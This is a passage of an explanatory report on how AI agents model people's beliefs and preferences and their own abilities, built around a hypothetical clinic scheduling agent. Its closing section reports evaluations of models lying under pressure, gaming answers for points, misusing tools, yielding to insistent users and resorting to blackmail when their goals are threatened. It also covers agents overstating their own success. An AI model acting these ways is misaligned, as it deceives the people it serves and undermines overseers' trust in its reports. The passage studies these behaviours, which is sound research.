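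The hardest test for frontier models requires them to act as well as predict. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of agents, usually two or three, in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. The test includes only tasks that agents could complete once everyone knew everything, so that failures would reflect trouble with beliefs rather than with physical actions. It also excludes tasks that need more than three levels of nested knowledge, which are hard even for people. On the hard tasks, none of seven frontier models completed any task in all three attempts, while on average they correctly answered 45.0% of direct questions about what their partners knew.

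Juneja and colleagues read 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In eight of them, an agent did its physical job but never made sure the teammate who needed to know was told. For example, one opened a fridge and didn't tell the agents whose success depended on it. In another seven, an agent held back a fact, such as which cabinet to use, until its partners had guessed wrong.

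| Test | Model | Naming the mental state | Using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence stories | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 28.9% |
| Counselling dialogues | GPT-5 | 93.5% | 14.7% |
| Counselling dialogues | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.7% | 83.1% |
| Household, hard tasks | GPT-5.4 | 44.2% | 3.3% |
| Household, hard tasks | Gemini Pro | 63.3% | 6.7% |
| Household, standard tasks | GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Household, standard tasks | Gemini Pro | 27.5% | 39.2% |

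The household figures are averages over single attempts. On the standard tasks, GPT-5.4 shows no gap and Gemini Pro's is reversed. Part of the gap on the hard tasks may come from how Juneja and colleagues made them. The program that wrote the hard tasks drew 90% of its examples from tasks that models had failed, compared with 80% for the standard set. Completing a task also takes a series of correct moves, while answering a question about a partner takes only one.

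The gap has narrowed a great deal for the best models when they only have to predict someone or match a choice, but it remains wide when they have to decide whom to tell, and when, over a series of moves. The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their developers have both released stronger models since.

### Beliefs that change over time

People also change their minds, so a record of what they believe can become wrong within hours. Saxena and colleagues tested this with stories in five stages. In one, Henry, a business analyst, notices suspicious activity in a hotel lobby, learns that the guests were on a scavenger hunt, then hears about thefts by staff and starts to investigate. One question asks how his belief changes over the stages and has seven or eight possible answers, so guessing would score about 14%.

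Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.7% over all the questions, and 32.6% with worked examples. When Saxena and colleagues gave the models a correct table of each character's beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions at every stage, Llama scored only 22.0%, Qwen 42.2% and GPT-oss 14.5%. Having the right record was not enough for these small models, because they also failed to reason about the changes in it.

This limits what a designer can gain by moving the record out of the model. Belief-tracking tests mostly present a sequence of events that changes what each character can see or remember, and an ordinary program can follow these changes exactly. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) therefore favours using the language model where it is reliable and other software for the exact tracking. The clinic's agent could easily use its message log for this, but someone or something would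 still have to work out how Ben's assistant will respond.

Asking agents to write down their beliefs has mixed effects too. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, built teams of three agents that delivered food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. Each agent had two optional modules. One made it write down what it expected its teammates to do, and the other made it write down its own beliefs about the city. A logic program checked those beliefs about the city for contradictions, and the agent had up to three attempts to fix any that it found.

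With GPT-4o, the districts stayed healthy whichever modules were on. Llama 3.1 8B did best with only the module about teammates, and its results varied a lot between set-ups. Weaker models often predicted their teammates wrongly, which made them coordinate worse. All five models in the test date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to current models. But an agent that writes down a wrong belief about a teammate may still plan around it.

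### Changing what others believe

An agent's own actions also change what other people believe. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses the term in its title for side effects on what others know or believe. Someone who secretly eats the cake in the fridge leaves a housemate falsely believing that there will be cake after dinner. If someone changes a shared password, the other user no longer knows it. Even a true belief can do harm. If a virtual assistant tells Bob that the mall is open, and he doesn't realise that a pandemic has made it unsafe, he may go there and catch the disease.

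Their main example is a simulated kitchen with cooking utensils in a corner cupboard and dishes in a cupboard on the right. A robot takes both out, cooks a meal and puts everything away before a human comes in to look for either the utensils or the dishes. The human did not watch the robot and can't see into closed cupboards. A robot that cares only about its own task puts everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest. Nothing is broken or missing, but a human who wants the dishes looks first in the cupboard on the right and loses 7 units of time and effort. A human who checks only that cupboard never finds them.

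The proposed remedy adds a term to the robot's reward for its last step:

*r*′ = α₁ × *r* + γ × α₂ × E[*V*(*h*, *s*)]

Here *r* is the robot's own reward, and *s* is the state in which it leaves the kitchen. *V*(*h*, *s*) is how well the human can expect to do from there, given *h*, everything the human has observed. E averages this over the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants and will do. The two α values set how much the robot's reward and the human's prospects count, and γ is the usual discount for later rewards. Including *h* makes the method sensitive to the human's beliefs, because a rearranged kitchen is worth less to someone who expects the old arrangement.

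With this term, the robot put everything back where it had found it and lost 4 units by doing so. Klassen and colleagues also tried a version that considered the human's welfare but assumed that the human could see everything. That robot moved everything to the right-hand cupboard, which would have been convenient for someone who could see through the doors. As a result, a human who wanted the utensils lost 1 unit.

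The same method worked in two other situations. In one, the robot's shortest route would knock over a "Wet Floor" sign, and the human would then slip and lose 10 units. The robot took a detour instead, losing 2 units. The version that assumed the human could see everything knocked the sign over, because a human who could see the water would not need the sign. In the other situation, the robot closed a cupboard of expired food. The human would otherwise have noticed the food, eaten it and become ill.

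These results depend on how much weight the human gets. Klassen and colleagues set the human's weight at 4.01 and the robot's at 1. With equal weights, the robot would have had no reason to put everything back. It thought the human was equally likely to want the dishes or the utensils, so using only the corner cupboard had an expected cost to the human of 3.5, less than the robot's cost of 4 for putting everything back.

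The remedy also needs a good model of the human, and in these experiments the researchers wrote the possible human strategies by hand. A workshop version, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, suggests that the robot could work them out by simulating the human. This assumes that the two have equivalent actions available and that the robot knows what the human can observe. The clinic's agent can't be sure what Ana has observed, since it knows which messages it sent her but not which ones she read. Real people also forget things, hold conflicting beliefs and miss obvious conclusions. Mistakes are hard to notice afterwards because, as McIlraith (2023) points out in the talk *Epistemic Side Effects*, nobody can inspect another person's beliefs the way they can see a broken vase.

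Even with a perfect model, the method penalises a false belief only if it makes the human do worse. Suppose Ana believes a doctor read her message when only the agent did, and knowing the truth would not change anything she does. The extra term gives the agent no reason to correct her. Anyone who thinks deceiving people is wrong in itself would have to add a separate penalty for it, which requires an explicit record of what Ana believes. Klassen and colleagues leave this problem open, along with what to do when the people affected want different things.

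The clinic's agent could cause a side effect of this kind by being helpful. Suppose it truthfully tells Ben's assistant that a slot has come up. The assistant doesn't know about Ana, so its estimate of Ben's chances rises from one in seven to near certainty, and it tells him to leave work. If the slot then goes to Ana, Ben has lost 1 unit for nothing. The agent could avoid this by also telling the assistant that another patient is waiting and how likely Ben is to get the slot. Ben loses 1 unit by leaving work and gains 5 if he gets the slot, so the assistant should send him only if his chance is better than one in five.

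## Inferring what people want, and how the inference fails

To predict what Ben's assistant will do, the scheduling agent has to know what Ben wants and what the assistant believes. People state only some of their wants, so an observer has to infer the rest from what they choose.

Suppose the clinic offers Ben's assistant an appointment tomorrow, and the assistant takes it. The scheduling agent might conclude that Ben would rather come tomorrow than today. Its confidence should depend on how reliably the assistant picks what suits Ben, and on whether the assistant knew that today was possible.

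### Noisy rationality

The standard model for this kind of inference is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people mostly choose what is best for them, with random slips that become rarer as more is at stake. The probability of a choice rises with the exponential of its value:

P(*choice*) = e^(β × *value of the choice*) ÷ Σ e^(β × *value of an option*)

The sum runs over every option the person had. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) call β the rationality constant. If β is 0, the person picks at random, and as β grows, their choices approach the best ones.

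Suppose the agent initially thinks it equally likely that tomorrow's appointment is worth 2 units more to Ben than today's or 2 units less. With β at 1, the assistant would pick tomorrow with probability e² ÷ (e² + 1) = 0.88 if Ben prefers tomorrow, and 0.12 if he prefers today. After seeing the assistant pick tomorrow, the agent puts the chance that Ben prefers tomorrow at 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.12), or 88%.

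That figure depends heavily on β, which nobody observes. With β at 0.1, the same choice would support only 55% confidence, and with β at 3, more than 99%. Developers who train language models on people's comparisons between answers usually keep β fixed. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering it for judgements that are likely to be biased, so that those judgements count for less.

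β covers only random slips. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, someone who fitted the formula perfectly would have to know exactly how good every option was and then choose noisily among them. A patient who is new to a clinic doesn't know which doctor suits them. Watching such a person learn may not reveal everything they want either, because someone who quickly settles on the best option says little about how they rank the others.

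The 88% is also correct only if the assistant chose between today and tomorrow. The clinic's booking page updates slowly, so suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the assistant did not know about today's slot. An assistant that knew only of tomorrow's slot would have taken it whatever Ben preferred. The probability of that choice is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.88 = 0.95 if Ben prefers tomorrow and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.65 if he prefers today. The chance that he prefers tomorrow falls to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.65), or about 60%, only a little above the even odds the agent started with.

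The problem is easy to fix here. The agent tells the assistant about today's slot, and the assistant confirms that Ben would gain 5 units from it. The rest of the example uses that figure.

### When small errors stay small

Misspecification is a mismatch between the model an observer uses to interpret someone's behaviour and how that person actually chooses. Every model of a person is misspecified to some degree. If a slightly wrong model could produce very wrong conclusions about what people want, there would be little point in improving the models, because no improvement would make them safe to rely on.

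*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one favorable and one unfavorable result. The unfavorable one applies wherever actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any model of a person, any set of observed actions and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person who behaves within that tolerance of the model in every situation, but whose wants the observer gets badly wrong. The observed actions are the most likely ones for that person, yet the squared error in the inferred wants is more than half the largest possible.

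The proof constructs a very strange person, who departs from the model only at the exact actions the observer happened to see and almost never takes the actions right next to them. It is as if a patient with one particular preference strongly favored appointments at 10:07 but almost never took 10:06 or 10:08, and the observer happened to see a booking for 10:07.

The good result rules such people out and gives a limit on the error:

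E[*squared error in the inferred wants*] ≤ (2 ÷ *c*) × *average divergence between the person and the model*

The divergence measures how far the model's predicted choices are from the person's real ones, averaged over the situations the person faces. *c* measures how sharply choice probabilities respond to changes in what the person wants. If *c* is 1 and the average divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, and halving the divergence halves this limit.

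The condition behind the limit is called log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as some want grows stronger, it must not become attractive again as the want grows stronger still. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if chocolate gets even better. But ordinary behaviour can break this rule. Patients with nothing wrong stay at home, those who would gain from a visit come in, and some who would gain most also stay at home because they are too ill to travel. An agent that took staying at home as a sign of good health would be wrong about this last group.

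Hong and colleagues also tested how the error behaves with simulated people, some of whom were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, and with real people. For the test with real people, they recorded ten players of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The observer had to infer the pad's position from the program's play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, which would mislead an observer who assumed expert play. As the observer's model moved from expert play towards the players' real behaviour, the error in the inferred position shrank without sudden jumps.

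Other theorists are less optimistic. Skalse and Abate studied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a person wants from a series of actions. Their *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inference goes wrong. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that even a very slightly wrong model of behaviour can lead to very large errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that most models of behaviour lose their guarantees if the observer is wrong about how steeply the person discounts the future, or about what the person's actions lead to.

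Hong and colleagues derived limits for errors of just those two kinds, so the results seem to clash. Much of the difference comes from their assumption that the data single out one set of wants. They say that they set the problem of ambiguity aside. But different wants often produce the same behaviour. A patient who skips check-ups may care little about their future health, or may care a great deal but discount the future steeply. An observer who assumes the wrong discount rate for the patient will pick the wrong explanation, and more data of the same sort won't help.

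The limits can also be too loose to be useful. For errors about what actions lead to, the limit on the divergence is the error multiplied by 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on the next step's reward compared with this one's. With two actions, a largest reward of 1 and γ at 0.9, the limit is 400 times the error. An error of 0.01 would allow a divergence of 4, which is 200 times the 0.02 in the example above.

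The experiments are more encouraging than the limits, but in each of them the observer had to find only a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, while the clinic's patients want many things at once. Better models of people probably lead to better inferences in most cases, but a designer can't count on it. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who trusts the limit when its condition fails could make a catastrophic inference without knowing it.

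### Type and degree

People depart from rationality in mostly systematic ways. They overestimate their control over chance events, expect good outcomes more often than they should, mind losses more than they enjoy gains, and neglect the future. Chan and colleagues simulated each of these tendencies in small decision problems and then tried to infer what the simulated people wanted. They used simulations because nobody can check the answer against a real person's true wants.

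Treating these people as noisily rational gave such poor results that it could be better to ignore their behaviour and keep the starting guess. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby, never having considered a larger one further off. An observer who assumes noisy rationality wrongly concludes that the person values the near reward nearly as much as the far one. Adding more random noise to the model would not fix this, because the person's mistakes are all in the same direction.

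The type of irrationality mattered more than its degree. In many cases, an observer who knew that the person was short-sighted but misjudged how short-sighted still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. So did an observer who modelled the short-sightedness as steep discounting when the person really stopped planning after a fixed number of steps. Suppose a patient chooses a five-minute phone call today over a full examination next week. If the clinic's agent realises that next week hardly figured in the choice, it can treat the choice as poor evidence of how much the examination is worth to the patient, without knowing whether the patient thinks two days ahead or three.

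Irrational behaviour can be easier to learn from than rational behaviour if the observer has an accurate model of the irrationality, though such a model is hard to get for real people. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers with four possible sets of preferences. Far-sighted drivers merged between the same two cars whatever their preferences. Short-sighted drivers did too, except those who cared a lot about speed, who tried to overtake by going off the road. Watching drivers who planned three steps ahead gave an observer about half of the available information about their preferences, while watching drivers who planned seven steps ahead gave almost none.

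### A wrong list of options

An observer can understand how someone chooses and still be wrong about which options they were choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because it is the only one they noticed. A robot that thinks the shopper also saw a cheap packet with more peanuts will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

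Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing routes across a grid with patches of lava, and gave a robot a wrong list of the routes the person could have chosen. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did for the person than it would have with the correct list. Negative regret means the wrong list happened to help.

| Robot's list compared with the person's | Which list has the best route | Average regret |
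|---|---|---|
| Leaves some routes out | Both | 0.04 |
| Adds some routes | Both | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Both | −0.001 |
| Adds some routes | Only the robot's | 0.228 |
| Leaves some out and adds others | Only the robot's | 2.059 |

When the best route was on both lists, the errors did little harm on average. The bad cases arose when the best route was never available to the person and the robot thought they had turned it down. In the worst of these, the person chose the best of their own poor options, which was the worst on the robot's list, so the robot inferred that they wanted the opposite of what they did. These cases were rare. The median regret was zero in every row, and a few extreme cases, including one with a regret of 24.7, account for much of the highest average.

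A realistic bias also misled the robot. In another experiment, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people tend to when they hear the word "goal". The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person did not consider it. The robot assumed the person had seen this route and rejected it, and its regret was 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards a long list of options, but that would not have protected the clinic's agent. Its list included both today and tomorrow, while the assistant may have known only about tomorrow. In that case, if Ben prefers today, the assistant could only choose the worst option on the agent's list, and an agent sure of its list would become 88% confident of the wrong answer. Freedman and colleagues also suggest that a robot could check its list with the person, as the agent did when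 it told the assistant about today's slot.

### How language models misread people

A language model doesn't apply an explicit formula with a β when it reads Ana's message, so researchers need experiments to find out what it assumes about people. They have found several recurring errors, though much of the evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced.

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models from 2024 predict people's choices in 9,831 gambling problems, such as whether to take $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always picking the higher expected value, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. GPT-4o came closer to people's real choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose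 instead of what people would.

Liu and colleagues also had models do the reverse and infer what someone liked from what they had picked. GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human observers. People also interpret each other's choices as more rational than they are. This makes the error hard to catch, because a person checking the agent's inference about what Ana wants would probably find it sensible.

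Newer models look at least as rational as older ones in their own choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble in 99.2% of trials when the gamble's expected value was higher than a sure amount, and in 2.6% when it was lower. The older GPT-4o mini did so in 82.9% and 53.6%. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains by default. Neither result is about predicting people. But in the 2024 experiments, models gave similar answers whether they were predicting a person's choice or choosing in the person's place, so a model whose own choices have become more rational may well predict more rational choices from others.

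Games test this more directly. In one, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two thirds. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50 and the best reply is about 33. If everyone else works that out, the best reply is 22, and so on down to 0. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, models often lose to people because they overestimate how far people will reason. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*, so none is newer than 2025. *Strategizing with AI* (2025), an early version of the study, also found that every model failed to recognize that 0 is the safest choice with only two players, where the lower number always wins.

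*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that larger models moved further from human play and closer to the theoretical solution. In a game where players pay into a common pot, people typically pay in less as the rounds go by, but the models did not, whatever their size, because they did not revise their beliefs about the other players. For the clinic's agent, failing to revise its beliefs could be the worse fault, because it could start out wrong about Ben's assistant and stay wrong despite a whole day of messages.

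However, "too rational" doesn't describe all of the models' behavior. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium products, such as two jars of jam. All of them, including GPT 5.4, chose the premium product more often when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat instead of a routine replacement. People do this as well, and the theory is that thinking of a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. In the ten models where Sun and colleagues could measure these two shifts, only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both. The models often made humanlike choices for some other reason, so an agent that used its own choices to explain Ana's could correctly predict what she picks but misunderstand why.

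**Expecting agreement.** People tend to overestimate how many others share their choices, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, tested four models with stories from the original experiments on the effect. In one story, students vote on whether to write a term paper alone or in groups. The researchers told the model which option it had chosen, then asked what percentage of people would agree. Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60% of people would choose to work alone when told it had chosen that, and 40% when told it had chosen group work.

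Each model showed the effect in three of the four stories, though generally less strongly than people do. The tests ran from February to June 2024, so current models may behave differently. Choi and colleagues found that repeated reasoning weakened the effect, which is some reason to expect less of it in models that reason at length.

A model that knows little about Ana may fall back on stereotypes about her age, sex or background. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models answer survey questions as particular people, giving the models only demographic details. Political leaning explained up to 67% of the variation in confidence in banks in the models' answers, compared with about 1.5% among real Americans. Larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one.

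Chen and colleagues compared the models with a simple lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with the same details. No model was more accurate than the table on American attitudes, and all of them were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it on values across 63 countries. When the researchers used the models' answers to choose which group a campaign should target, the answers exaggerated the gaps between groups two to four times and led to the wrong choice at least half the time.

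*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found nearly the reverse. Models playing members of groups that differ a lot in real life often gave very similar answers. The direction of the error probably depends on the task, with models exaggerating group differences on politics and values. But the studies all found that differences between individuals disappear. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found that answers from GPT-4o mini and Llama clustered more tightly than people's, even when the models were playing individuals, and that the models invented sharp differences between groups.

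A test that measures only averages can miss all this. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) notes that a model can match a group's average closely while being wrong about every individual in it. Within both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model matched the averages better by stereotyping more. The problem was smaller when the model learned the same personal details over a conversation than when it got them in a compact profile. This is a reason for the clinic's agent to work from what Ana has written and ignore the demographic fields in her file unless they matter medically.

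**Deciding where people hesitate.** *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a choice much like the clinic's, but with higher stakes. Two patients need the same kidney, and they differ in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The models date from 2025 or earlier, with Gemini 2.5 Pro among the newest. Across 14 such pairs, 17.31% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.24% to 6.19% for the eight models in that comparison.

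Those figures alone don't show that the models were too decisive. Repeated answers from one model are not a sample of different respondents, and the 17% mostly reflects disagreement between people, each of whom may have been quite sure. A second experiment, in which Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, gives better evidence. People chose the coin in nearly all the scenarios, while the models rarely chose it. Replacing the coin with "I need more information" made little difference.

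The models also had firmer priorities than people. People usually favoured the younger patient but might choose the older one if the younger drank heavily and was seriously ill. The two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time. Some models also gave little weight to patients' dependents, who aren't patients themselves but would be affected by who received the kidney.

Training on people's decisions improved the models' predictions but did not teach them when to hesitate. After training on 3,960 examples, four open models chose the coin fairly often, but more than 60% of those choices came in cases where people had made up their minds. The models also missed more than 75% of the cases where people did hesitate. An agent therefore needs a way to tell when it should wait and gather more information, because hesitating in the wrong cases does not help a patient.

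### The value of asking

The clinic's agent can work this out from the numbers it already has. Without further information, it gives Ana the slot, because that yields 4.4 on average, compared with 4 for giving it to Ben.

Suppose the agent can first ask Ana about her symptoms, and her answer will settle whether her case is urgent. There is a 0.3 chance that it is urgent, in which case Ana gets the slot, worth 10, and a 0.7 chance that it is routine, in which case Ben gets the slot, worth 4. The expected value with asking is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, compared with 4.4 without asking. The value of asking is the difference, 5.8 − 4.4 = 1.4. The agent should ask unless the expected loss from asking is greater than that, for example because the slot might lapse while Ana replies.

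Now suppose the agent misreads her message and puts the chance of urgency at 0.1. A system that expects people to be too rational could easily make this mistake, reasoning that anyone with an urgent problem would have said so clearly. Ana's average falls to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the agent picks Ben, who averages 4. If it asked first, it would expect 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, only 0.6 more. If asking subtracts 1 unit, the agent won't ask.

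| Chance that Ana's case is urgent | Expected value without asking | Expected value with asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.0 (Ben) | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 (either) | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 (Ana) | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 (Ana) | 7.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 (Ana) | 9.4 | 0.2 |

Asking is most valuable when the two options look equally good to the agent, and less valuable as the agent grows surer of either answer. So the same error that makes the agent choose badly also makes it underestimate the value of asking. If the true chance is 0.3, an agent that gives Ben the slot without asking gets 4, when asking would have got it 5.8. The gain of 1.8 is three times what the agent estimated.

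The agent can protect itself by considering more than one reading of how Ana writes. Suppose it gives two readings equal odds. If she writes as a calm, rational person would, the chance of urgency is 0.1. If fear makes her write unclearly when something is badly wrong, the chance is 0.5. The average is 0.3, which brings the value of asking back to 1.4. The agent only has to accept that the second reading is possible, even if it doesn't know which one is right.

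Real answers are less reliable than the one in this calculation. If Ana's answer is right 80% of the time, whether or not her case is urgent, asking is worth about 0.8. Asking is worth nothing if she would call her case urgent either way, and she has some reason to do that if she knows about Ben. It is harder to exaggerate in answer to specific questions, such as whether she has a fever and how high it is, than in answer to "is it urgent?".

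People leave out preferences as well as symptoms. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) notes that users sometimes put a word like "cheap" or "eco" in a request but are unlikely to do so consistently. It suggests that assistants ask about such preferences before starting a task, then store the answers. Storing an answer saves asking again, but the answer can go out of date, for example when a patient who preferred morning appointments starts a new job.

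### Wants, welfare and paternalism

The question worth 1.4 is about Ana's symptoms. "Do you want to be seen today?" would be worth nothing, because she would say yes whether her case was urgent or routine. She wants the same thing in both cases, but how much the appointment would help her differs.

Inference from choices has the same limitation, because the "value" in the noisy-rationality formula is whatever guides the person's choice, which may not be what makes their life go well. If welfare depends on experience, wants are only a clue to it. Even many who base welfare on preferences count only the wants a person would keep if they knew the facts. A patient may want today's slot because they think their test results are back. If the results won't arrive until tomorrow, the agent should tell them and let them choose again.

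Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice, against their will, for their own good. Suppose a patient, Ana, reports a high fever but says she would rather come tomorrow because nobody can look after her children today. An agent that booked her in today anyway, or hid tomorrow's appointments from her, would be acting paternalistically, even if it was right about the fever. It could instead warn her about the risk of waiting and ask whether a phone call today would help, which would leave the decision with her.

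By contrast, if the agent gives Ben the slot when Ana wants it, it acts for his sake and not hers. She may object, and the agent has to defend the decision as a fair way to share a scarce appointment. It would be dishonest to tell her that waiting was for her own good.

Overriding people is easiest to defend when they can't judge for themselves, as when a fever has left someone confused. Even then, the agent has to be right about their condition and about what they would want with a clear head. Both judgements come from its model of the person, which is subject to all the errors described above. An agent that overrides Ana instead of asking her loses the chance to correct those errors, since she might have mentioned the children.

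## What an agent should know about itself

The clinic's agent can misjudge Ana because her message is unclear, or because the agent is bad at reading unclear messages. It needs a record of its performance to know how far to trust its reading. Several other facts about the agent affect the people it deals with, so its self-model should include them too.

| What to record | Entry for the clinic's agent | What can go wrong without it |
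|---|---|---|
| Abilities and error rates | Its triage is right 80% of the time | It trusts a wrong reading and doesn't ask Ana |
| Role and authority | It may fill free slots but may not extend anyone's shift | It promises Ben a slot before the nurse has agreed to stay |
| Interests that could bias it | The clinic scores it on how fast it fills slots | It favours whoever replies first |
| Habitual tendencies | It often gives way when someone pushes back | Persistent people get slots that sicker people need |
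| Effects of its presence | Some patients write more curtly to software than to a receptionist | It mistakes a short message for a mild complaint |
| Other instances | Nine other clinics use the same agent | All ten send patients to the same place |

The entry on interests can change a decision by itself. So far, giving Ana the slot is worth 4.4 and giving it to Ben is worth 4. Suppose the clinic's scoring gives the agent 0.5 units whenever it fills a slot within a minute, and only Ben's assistant replies that fast. If the agent counts this bonus, Ben's total rises to 4.5 and he gets the slot, although no patient is better off. An agent that knows about the bonus can leave it out of the sum. A tendency to favour AI systems from its own model family would belong in the same entry.

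The entry on other instances matters when many copies face the same choice. Suppose each of the ten clinics has one patient it can't fit in, and a nearby walk-in centre has room for three. Each agent sees three free places and sends its patient there, so ten people arrive and seven have travelled for nothing. If the agents know about each other, each could try to reserve a place before sending its patient, or send its patient with a probability of 0.3, so that three arrive on average. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second copy asked to check the agent's reading of Ana's message may well misread it in the same way.

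### Trusting its own triage

The agent puts the chance that Ana's case is urgent at 0.3. Suppose it now runs her message through a triage step, which finds no sign of urgency. How far the agent should lower its estimate depends on how accurate the triage step is.

If the triage is right 95% of the time for both urgent and routine cases, it wrongly clears 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 of all patients and rightly clears 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. The chance that Ana's case is urgent even though it was cleared is 0.015 ÷ (0.015 + 0.665), or 2.2%. If the triage is right only 80% of the time, the chance is 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.56), or 9.7%.

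Either way, the agent would give Ben the slot unless it learned more. Asking Ana gains 6 units (10 instead of 4) if her case is urgent and nothing otherwise, so the expected gain from asking is 6 units times the probability that her case is urgent. Suppose asking also reduces the outcome's value by 0.3 units.

| Accuracy the agent assumes | Chance that Ana's case is urgent | Value of asking | Does it ask? |
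|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (its own belief) | 2.2% | 0.13 | No |
| 80% (its measured record) | 9.7% | 0.58 | Yes |

The agent should ask unless its accuracy is above about 89%. Both versions care equally about Ana and reason correctly from their beliefs, but only the one that knows its track record asks. Of every 1,000 patients the triage clears, the overconfident agent expects about 22 to be urgent cases, but about 97 are.

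Language models make this kind of mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model could decline a contract or accept it, gaining $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. Every model overestimated its chances, even after seeing its own failures. The models' choices were roughly rational given those estimates, so their poor results came mainly from overconfidence.

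The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 accepted fewer contracts as their failures mounted, and earned much more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. The models that improved had become only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. They gained mostly by accepting less work, which suggests that even a crude correction for overconfidence is useful.

More recent tests still find overconfidence. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that models asked to predict their success at command-line tasks overestimated it by 13 to 41 percentage points, with GLM-5.2 the least overconfident and the small Qwen3.5-9B the most. On the harder of two sets of tasks, the models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success fell. Models can also be overconfident after they have attempted a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model estimated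 after attempting its tasks that it had succeeded in 77% of them, when the true figure was 22%.

### Asking a model how it behaves

An agent's habits are harder to summarise than its error rate. The clinic might want to know how often its agent gives way when Ben's assistant insists, and the simplest way to find out would be to ask the agent. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether such answers are informative.

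They used nine behavioural evaluations, which measured:

- bias according to an applicant's demographics
- knowledge of academic subjects
- abandoning a correct answer when a user insists on a different one
- choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
- misusing tools under pressure
- lying under pressure
- breaking an airline's booking policy when a customer demands it
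- handing such customers over to a human
- serious misconduct, such as blackmail, when the model's goals are under threat

Six of the twelve model entries were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning.

Each evaluation covers a range of situations. In the test of giving way, for example, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model abandoned correct answers in each academic subject, then compared these rates with the model's predictions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly with the behaviour, and 0 would mean that they did not track it. A model that gave the same prediction for every situation scored 0, as Llama 3.3 70B did when it predicted that it would never give way in any subject.

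The controls either replace the question about the model with one about AI agents in general, or have other models answer it. If a model has special information about itself, its predictions of its own behaviour should be more accurate than those from either control.
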